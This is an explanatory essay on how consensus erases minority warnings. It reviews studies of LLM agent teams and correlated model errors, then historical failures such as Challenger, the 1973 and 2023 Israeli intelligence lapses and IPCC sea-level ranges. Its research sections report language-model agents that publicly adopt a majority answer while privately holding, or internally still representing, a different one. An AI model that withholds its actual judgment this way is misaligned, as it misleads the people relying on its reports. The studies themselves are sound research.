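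To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues gave nine language models a hidden-profile task. Five agents had to choose between two job candidates, and a shared briefing favored the weaker one. In each of three rounds, an agent could recommend a candidate and reveal one private finding. The software also asked the agent for its answer in a separate query, telling it that nobody else would see the reply. The researchers gave some teams no special instruction, told some to value cohesion, and told others to be honest, adding that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement."

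The honesty instruction reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion, while the cohesion instruction pushed agents toward the majority. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others but still stayed above their threshold under all three instructions, because their private answers moved to the majority's side so often that the threshold was very low. Turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting made discussion more useful in all six models tested. The reasoning models also mostly shared evidence for their own choice, so the weaker GPT-4o Mini shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion.

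A follow-up controlled what agents said in public. When the software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. When it published every private answer, only GPT-4o Mini's teams improved. The other three models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so telling these newer models to speak up can't fix much.

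The term "withholding" is also broader than it sounds, because it covers any round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately preferring another, even if new evidence has just persuaded the agent to switch. When reasoning models switched this way, the evidence shared by then usually did favor the majority. The model's predictions of how often teams recover from a wrong start are also too low, because it leaves out the private facts that come to light during discussion. It ranked the teams correctly on this task and two of three others, so it is useful for predicting where discussion will help, though it predicts the size of the benefit poorly.

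### What happens inside a model that gives in

Asking an agent privately still only produces another statement. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) instead examined the calculations inside four open models. It used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located requires identifying Spain first. After an agent correctly answered Madrid, three scripted peers, like those in Asch's experiment, all said Rome, and the agent answered again.

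When an agent switched its answer to Rome, Ni and Zou checked whether "Spain" was still active inside it. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal state into the words it is close to producing. The score is how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments, minus how often an unrelated country or other entity did. They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden, in case "Spain" was active only because the agent could see "Madrid."

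| Model | Gave in (first answer visible) | Gave in (hidden) | Premise score (visible) | Premise score (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening "Spain" brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated entity. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

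Ni and Zou warn that this doesn't show that the agent believes its first answer. A model may work out "Spain" from the question regardless of the answer it gives. A low score doesn't prove that the agent changed its mind either. In another control, a coordinator told agents which answer to give regardless of what they believed, and the premise almost disappeared in three of the four models. The method also works only on facts a model has already learned, which were 3–9% of those available. When agents debated freely, votes inferred from their internal states were no more accurate than their stated votes in the first round. The technique might help flag a suspicious consensus for a person to check, but its results aren't a good reason to overturn a vote.

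### Facts lost on the way to agreement

A lone agent's facts can matter more than its vote. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a method for tracking both facts and positions during a discussion. It breaks an issue's background into individual facts and marks those whose omission could change someone's judgment. Each agent gets some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. After each of three rounds, another model checks which facts and positions remain in the agents' replies.

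The researchers ran 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues through groups of agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. By the last round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's reply, and the agents' positions had moved closer together. Repetition accounted for only part of the loss. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they talked to each other and 19% when they went through three rounds without interacting.

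Specific facts disappeared more often than general ones. A discussion of the dam might keep "there are concerns about the site" and lose "an old survey found a fault under it." A judge could recover the lost facts from the full transcript but not from the closing statements alone.

Wan and colleagues also tested groups on moral cases with a clear answer that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the groups got 19% of them wrong. Lost facts probably explain part of this. The instability that Hao and colleagues found might also contribute, because Wan and colleagues had picked only cases that the model got right the first time.

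Besides dropping a true minority report, an agent group can adopt a false one. When one agent received false information and an opposing position, the falsehood appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognized all of these falsehoods when it could see the full article.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

When agents agree on a factual question, they may have found the answer. If three of four peers are right, the fourth should usually join them. But a question of value has no correct answer to find. Suppose the town assigns one agent to speak for the family with the graves. If that agent adopts the majority's view, it no longer represents the family, and the officials do not learn whether the family would accept the dam.

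Agents' agreement on contested questions may also reflect the model they run on. Wan and colleagues gave groups of agents moral dilemmas that had divided human judges and news issues likely to divide people. The agents started with different facts and positions, but in 59–76% of cases the group's final majority matched the answer their underlying model gave when asked directly.

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether using different models would help. Three agents argued for rival policies on child welfare or housing, and seven evaluators then ranked the policies, each from an assigned outlook such as caution or efficiency. When the same small model played every part, the leading policy got an average of 5.6 of the seven votes on child welfare and 4.5 on housing. With seven different models, it got 4.5 and 3.4. (The lowest possible figure is 3.)

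That is a large change, but more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean better representation. Three evaluators with the same cautious outlook behaved quite differently, so some of the new variety came from the models' quirks. Sela had a stronger model score how well each evaluator's reasoning fit its outlook. By that measure, the results were trustworthy for only about half of the expected conflicts between outlooks. Filtering evaluators by quality can also remove minority views. Giving better-scoring evaluators more weight reduced the leading policy's advantage on child welfare but increased it on housing, where the best-scoring evaluators mostly favored the same policy.

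The ten-member panel's question has a true answer that nobody can look up, so it makes sense to keep the separate estimates, as one would keep separate views on a question of values.

### Which remedies work?

Mixing models also helps preserve facts, though less. On news issues, groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 36% for groups of different GPT models. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions from converging but didn't reliably preserve the facts. Tak and colleagues found that mixed groups started with a wider range of answers, which made them improve more on average but also made them worse at keeping their best member's answer. Mixing can't help when different models start with the same error.

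Showing agents their own earlier answers takes little extra computation, and in Ni and Zou's experiment it made three of the four models give in less, with a large reduction for the smaller Qwen model. Llama gave in more. The experiment included only questions that agents had first answered correctly, so it couldn't show whether the same reminder would also make them keep wrong answers. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention meant to reduce harmful switching, but it also suppressed helpful switches from wrong answers to right ones, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

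Sela tried three designs based on the Delphi method, and all three failed. When evaluators saw everyone's critiques, they switched to whichever policy nobody had criticized. When they saw critiques only from an opposing outlook, a single counterargument often made them switch. When they reread their own reasoning to check it against their outlook, no vote changed in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position or abandon it completely. A human expert can lower an estimate from 20% to 10% after hearing about a backup system, and a simulated panel that can't make such adjustments is a poor substitute for a real one. Larger models may well be more flexible, but these designs haven't been tried on them.

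Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of evidence, tracking caveats explicitly, and checking both before the group settles on an answer. They haven't tested these ideas, but other results make them look promising. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiment, agents decided which findings to reveal, and teams almost never chose the right candidate unless enough of the evidence was revealed. Requiring every agent to fill in a shared record before seeing anyone's recommendation would take away their choice about what to reveal, and would also preserve their first answers.

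## What happens to dissent when many people consult the same few AI models?

People who never meet can still end up with the same view if they all ask the same AI model. Suppose ten towns are building dams from the same flawed design, and each hires a reviewer who has a 70% chance of missing the flaw. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 3%, and anyone who finds it can warn the other towns. If they all repeat one model's answer, and the model also has a 70% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that nobody finds it is 70%.

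None of these reviewers felt pressure to agree, and none copied a colleague. The average reviewer is no worse than before, but the mistakes no longer vary between towns. This loss is also hard to see from outside, because ten separate reports with the same conclusion look like strong evidence.

### Counting independent judges

Correlated error is the tendency of several judges or models to be wrong about the same questions. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. If $N$ equally reliable judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their effective number is

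$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Averaging $N$ independent estimates divides the variance of the error by $N$, because the mistakes partly cancel. Correlated mistakes cancel less, so averaging divides the variance only by $N_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of independent judges. If the judges' errors have a positive correlation $\rho$, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges there are.

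*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to AI traders. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price reflects their combined opinion. A market of ten copies of one model picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

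The researchers also ran models from four families separately. Errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and at 0.40 between models from different families. For ten judges, that gives

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.68}\approx 1.4,\qquad \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.40}\approx 2.2$$

Part of the cause seems to be a late stage of training in which developers teach a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. But most of the models were small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may make shared mistakes unusually common.

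Stronger models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Across three datasets, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. On one dataset, 9% of the models' unanimous answers were wrong, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

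An answer was "right" in this test if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

The largest survey of the problem is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. (Random picking is a generous comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.)

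Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch by asking a second model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable by anyone's standards. But if 20 public agencies used models to decide which comments deserved attention, all 20 could miss the same unusual warning.

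### Do people pick up the models' errors?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events whose outcomes were already public. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, so by the formula above the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

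The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because the study measured each forecast against what happened. Two people who say 50% to every question will be 50 points too low whenever the event occurs and 50 points too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors will correlate perfectly even if neither influences the other.

Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they were also moving toward the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced anyone.

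This is weak evidence that people are safe from the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it used the first forecast recorded after February 1, 2023, when chatbots were still new. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The site's published median, which gives recent forecasts more weight, might not move if only a few users copied a chatbot.

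Before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus users already tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas where the models do, although the comparison covers only five areas. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a chatbot will often confirm a common mistake when a forecaster asks it to check a forecast.

More recent evidence comes from academic peer review, where editors want reviewers to notice different problems. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used AI models to list the criticisms in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The share of the shorter list that also appeared in another review of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. A third review added an average of 5.5 new problems, down from 6.1, even though reviews contained no fewer criticisms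 than before.

Across the two conferences, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Shared wording can explain only part of this gap, because overlap rose by less than one point when a model rewrote older human reviews. But the study can't show that AI caused the higher overlap, because reviewers who use AI may differ from others in other ways. Overlap also increased among unflagged reviews. AI models extracted the criticisms and wrote the study's code and text, which is a good reason to repeat the study independently.

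The same pattern appears in writing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarizes experiments in which ChatGPT made individual people's stories more creative but made the stories as a group more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals is becoming less varied in style. It describes a feedback loop in which models favor common phrases and ideas, people absorb these from the models, and the range of human expression narrows. Writers have little reason to resist this narrowing because each of them may be better off using a model.

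### Shared errors or hard questions?

Some of this correlation may come from the questions rather than the models. Suppose two judges each get 10% of the questions wrong on the easy half of a test and 70% wrong on the hard half. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they will correlate at 0.375 across the whole test. That is close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between model families.

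*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two question sets from the 2025 survey with a statistical model that accounted for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of AI models agreed slightly less than expected. Garg worked on both studies.

But the analysis inferred a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model looks like a hard question. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those models' errors didn't seem correlated until the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that whether errors look correlated depends on both the baseline and the models in the comparison, and that analysts should test several.

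Kohli avoided part of this circularity by judging difficulty from how much human annotators disagreed. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure. This doesn't settle the dispute, because questions that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that confuse models. For a town deciding whether to trust ten identical answers, the correlation matters more than its cause. But the cause affects the choice of remedy, since human reviewers won't help much if they find the question equally hard.

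### Similar wording, different ideas

A second objection is that AI may be making people's work look more alike without changing its substance. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to coding contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the code became more similar in details such as variable names. By May 2026, 92% of programs that set a starting number for their random choices used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The approaches people took to the problems did not become more similar over time.

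Burtch thinks contestants told the AI which method to use and left the details to it, so only the details converged. Kaggle also rewards people for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to try something different, while a committee trying to finish a risk assessment on deadline has no such incentive. The peer-review results suggest that substance can converge too, perhaps because a reviewer who asks a model to find a paper's weaknesses is delegating the main part of the job.

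### When every group gets the same objection

A tool that asks a model for the best objection to a plan leaves the choice of what to worry about to the model. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated AI reviews of 60 papers and found that the models reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones, especially in the sections on weaknesses and questions.

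One AI reviewer can still be useful. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's comments sometimes overlapped with a human reviewer's comments about as much as a second human's did. The first AI reviewer may therefore add about as much variety as another person would, but the second and third add much less. AI reviewers may also neglect the same topics. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), they were especially likely to criticize weak comparisons with earlier methods, while humans complained particularly often that papers paid too little attention to computing costs.

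If the town asks a chatbot for the strongest objection to its dam, the answer might cover cost overruns, displaced families and earthquakes. These are sensible points, and some may be new to the council. But if the old survey exists only in a filing cabinet and the engineer's memory, no model can include it in an answer. The council could then record in its minutes that it had considered the strongest objection, which would make the engineer's warning seem less necessary.

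The hydrologist has a different problem, because a model trained on her colleagues' papers will probably repeat their estimate. An AI that argues against the majority can make a lone dissenter feel less isolated, but in her case it might argue about earthquakes while endorsing the estimate she disputes.

It would be safer to let people choose the objection and have the model develop it. The engineer could describe the survey and ask for the strongest case that the fault matters. The town would still get the model's help with the argument, and the fact would come from the person who knows it.

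### Varying the advice or asking people first

Some remedies make the models' answers more varied. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making some copies answer more randomly reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to 0.40. Mixing families also preserves more facts in debates between agents.

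*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates an AI that recommends a random option from its top tenth instead of always recommending the best one. A dissent tool could similarly pick at random from its ten best objections, so that ten towns would examine different weaknesses. None of these methods can supply a fact that is missing from every model.

Recording people's judgments before they consult an AI can bring out such facts if the form asks for reasons as well as a number. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that a private first judgment can preserve extra evidence, while early advice can supply knowledge that a person lacks. A panel can get both benefits by collecting private estimates before and after the AI's advice, as the IDEA protocol does before and after a discussion. The first estimates then show whether the nine already agreed before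 they saw the model's answer.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter separation of human and AI judgments using data from ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. This method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than letting a person see the AI's advice and then decide. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

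When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses, but nobody knows how often it is right about rare catastrophes. The method also stops as soon as one person and the AI agree. If the ten-member panel used it to decide whether the risk exceeds 1%, the first person asked would probably be one of the nine. If the AI agreed with that person, nobody would ask the lone expert. The panel would do better to keep the method's independent first judgments but collect them from all ten members.

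Experts' first judgments are less independent if they have already used a chatbot to read up on the subject, so the panel should also ask which models each person consulted. Suppose the nine had relied on one model so heavily that their errors correlated at 0.68, and the lone expert had not used it. The nine would then count as only about 1.4 independent experts. If all ten were otherwise equally reliable, her estimate should get a weight of about 42% instead of 10%, and the pooled risk would be about 8%. But the 0.68 comes from copies of a model. People who consult a model also bring their own knowledge, so the real correlation on a panel could be much lower.

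## Have warnings of catastrophe been lost to group agreement?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, where little is at stake if a group drops a correct minority answer. Real disasters are a harder test of the claim that agreement suppresses warnings. In each case, it helps to ask whether nobody voiced the warning, whether it was left out of the record or the final calculation, or whether officials accepted it but didn't act.

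### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned the evening before that the O-rings might seal too slowly in the cold.

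The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On a conference call with NASA managers, Thiokol advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The evidence was mixed, because the most soot had leaked past a seal on the 53°F flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

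George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for five minutes but took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of it. A senior executive then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

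Lund said later that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that it was safe to fly, but that evening his team had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

Thiokol didn't need proof of danger to justify its first suggestion, which was to wait until noon or the afternoon. If waiting was a hundredth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, a 1% chance of disaster was enough to justify it. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, noted that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. But if every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 48% of the time. Mulloy also worried that a 53°F rule could delay the launch until April. That would have been much worse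 than waiting a few hours, but NASA could have waited for warmer weather that day without adopting a permanent rule.

The warning was lost mainly on its way from the discussion to the people with the final say. One executive signed Thiokol's faxed recommendation to launch. Mulloy and his manager considered the matter resolved at their level and didn't report it to the shuttle program's leaders. The director of their NASA center heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had settled it. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about them.

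The engineers who spoke all opposed the launch and their managers overruled them, so this wasn't a case of a lone dissenter giving in to a majority. Boisjoly said he stayed silent at the end of the call because he had had his say and thought managers were entitled to decide, though conformity might also explain the silence. Asking for objections after the bosses have announced a decision is a poor way to find out what people think. If the fax had included each engineer's own recommendation, the officials above Mulloy could have seen that the people who knew the seals best still opposed the launch.

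### A disaster in which nobody broke the rules

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, some social scientists saw the launch as a case of groupthink, in which overconfident group members censor their own doubts and dismiss outsiders.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a rival account. She had chosen the case because she thought NASA had broken its own safety rules. Halfway through a year of reading the testimony, she told Times Higher Education, she realized that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules." For example, Mulloy had waived a restriction on launching with the O-ring problem before each of six consecutive flights. Vaughan says the commission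 mistook these waivers for recklessness, when they were part of a formal procedure (quoted in Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find unexpected damage to an O-ring, officially acknowledge the danger, review the evidence, and accept the risk for the next flight. In each review, they compared the damage with what they had accepted in the previous one, so the standard slipped a little every time without anyone deciding to lower it. According to Psych Safety's summary of her argument, the launch resulted from conformity to the organization's norms, not from anyone knowingly gambling with lives.

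Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. Mulloy said he didn't report the argument to his superiors because no launch rule had been broken and no waiver was needed. The booster project had also stopped logging O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer triggered reports to senior managers. But Boisjoly and Lund said the usual burden of proof was reversed that evening, which is harder to explain as routine.

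The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers suppressed a warning they knew to be serious, dissenters need protection and a way to raise concerns without going through their bosses. If the managers honestly thought the risk was normal, an alarm that sounds only when someone breaks a rule won't help. It would be better to keep the original safety standard on record, compare every new exception with it, and preserve people's reasons for objecting to each one.

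### Israel in 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could take on Israel's, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept."

Some officers saw the danger, but their warnings were lost. In the first days of October, a young intelligence officer in the Southern Command, Benjamin Siman-Tov, twice wrote that Egypt's military exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior didn't pass the reports on. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* describes testimony from another officer, Yosef Zeira, that Aman intimidated dissenters and that he had to leave a meeting because he wouldn't retract his view.

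The head of Aman, Eli Zeira (Yosef's uncle), also kept information from the government. According to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*, he received a warning nearly 24 hours before the attack and withheld it for over ten hours. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that officers repeatedly begged him to activate a secret source of intelligence called the "special means," but he refused until the morning of the attack. The defense minister and the army's chief of staff thought the source was already active and had found nothing important.

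The officials therefore mistook a lack of information for reassurance. Readers can make the same mistake when an expert report mentions no dissent, because they can't tell whether the experts all agreed or nobody asked whether they did.

Group agreement mattered more here than in the Challenger case, because the concept shaped how people interpreted new evidence. But a shared belief doesn't explain why one man could withhold a warning for ten hours. A better summary of experts' views wouldn't have prevented that, though a second route for warnings to reach the government might have.

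### The devil's advocate office

After the war, Israel set up a devil's advocate office inside Aman on the advice of the Agranat Commission, which had investigated the failure. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, who had recently led Aman's research division, gives a favorable account of how the office worked. Experienced officers whom the other analysts respected wrote papers attacking the official assessments and sent them directly to the head of Aman and all major decision makers. They also wrote about possible disasters that nobody expected.

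Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo, and Kuperwasser says senior officers didn't criticize those who did. Yet few analysts wrote one. He suggests the official assessments may already have included their views. Analysts may also have doubted that a memo would do any good, and an organization can't tell which explanation is right from the lack of memos alone.

The United States considered a similar office after its own analysts failed to predict the war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, explains why it never created one. In interviews for a 1974 proposal, intelligence managers said analysts should settle their differences while writing a report. Some thought a person playing devil's advocate would drift into extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agency had no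 reason to think correct. Managers were more willing to use a devil's advocate when the minority view, if correct, would have very serious consequences, which is the reasoning behind a low precaution threshold. According to the proposal, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to make a difference.

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking around 250 hostages. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that Israel's office had by then shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Even so, its head had challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He warned senior officials in writing on September 21 and 26 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, repeated the warning in a speech, and presented his case to the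 head of military intelligence on September 27.

This warning wasn't lost at either of the first two points, because someone voiced it, wrote it down and took it to senior leaders. But the official assessment didn't change, so the warning didn't affect decisions. Hanauer and Connell doubt that even a much larger office would have convinced Israel's leaders. The warning also understated what happened, as its author had imagined attacks and kidnapping attempts rather than an invasion.

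Other warnings came from junior staff. Women watching the border through cameras reported people with maps examining the fence and digging near it, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. A commander threatened one of them with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense." A noncommissioned officer in another intelligence unit wrote that Hamas had practiced a large attack and could carry it out on command, and a senior officer replied that this sounded imaginary.

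Hanauer and Connell point out that these warnings ranged from bare observations to confident predictions, which made it easy to dismiss each one as unclear or alarmist. They recommend the system that US intelligence agencies use, in which phrases such as "very likely" stand for set ranges of probability and analysts state separately how confident they are. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that an hour's notice would have let him close roads and put local security squads on alert. Those precautions would have required so little that even a low estimated probability of attack could have justified them.

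Their report relies heavily on journalism, because Israel had not set up an independent inquiry. The army's first investigations did not cover how it had handled reports of Hamas's plans dating back to 2018. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reports that the chief of staff has since appointed a panel to examine this. Reform may not follow quickly. Roll's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* says that earlier mistakes also led to reviews, but that institutions resisted major change and politicians lacked the resolve to impose it.

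### Sea-level rise

Warnings about melting ice sheets disappeared in a different way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings together hundreds of scientists to assess published research, and governments approve its summary line by line. Its 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. That range left out the possibility that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea faster in the future, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to model it.

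The report disclosed that faster ice flow might add another 10 to 20 centimeters and that larger values couldn't be ruled out. But a planner who looked only at the headline range would have seen a maximum of 59 centimeters and missed the warning, just as someone who sees only a panel's median misses the lone expert's 20%.

In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the pursuit of consensus often leads climate assessments to set aside uncertainties about how the climate system works. They said that consensus had helped early on to establish that climate change was real, but that policymakers now also needed to hear about extreme possibilities it might leave out. They recommended giving more weight to evidence from outside the main computer models, asking experts directly for their probability estimates, and describing where an assessment's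 authors had disagreed.

The IPCC had a reasonable defense, since a range based on guesswork could also have misled planners. But leaving the process out of the range had the same practical effect as assuming it would add nothing.

An expert elicitation later supplied some of the missing numbers. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. For 5°C of warming, their median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimeters to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimeters. When they included the other causes of sea-level rise, they found at least a 5% chance that the total would exceed two meters.

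The designer of a nuclear plant can't ignore that 5%, though someone building a cheap fence near the beach probably can. The number is uncertain because it depends on a few people, as most of the experts on that panel received no weight. Publishing it still gave planners a figure to test their plans against.

The IPCC's 2021 report handled the problem better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100. It also said that a rise approaching two meters by 2100, and five meters by 2150, could not be ruled out, and showed this as a separate line on its chart. The report labeled this higher projection "low confidence," meaning that the evidence was limited or disputed. This let the report include the warning without claiming agreement that such a rise was probable.

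Readers can still misunderstand the main range. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so there may be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value falls outside the range. A planner who treats 101 centimeters as the worst case makes a mistake the IPCC tried to prevent.

Of these cases, the 2007 range best fits the claim about group agreement. Nobody silenced the scientists who were worried about ice sheets, but their group had to agree on a number, and the easiest way to agree was to leave out the part it couldn't settle.

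### Disagreement about AI risk

If discussion tends to erase alarming minority views, then months of argument about human extinction should have produced convergence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on particular risks. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports their final median estimates, including those of the experts on each risk:

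| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap on AI. The institute then tried again with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an eight-week project with 22 people. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

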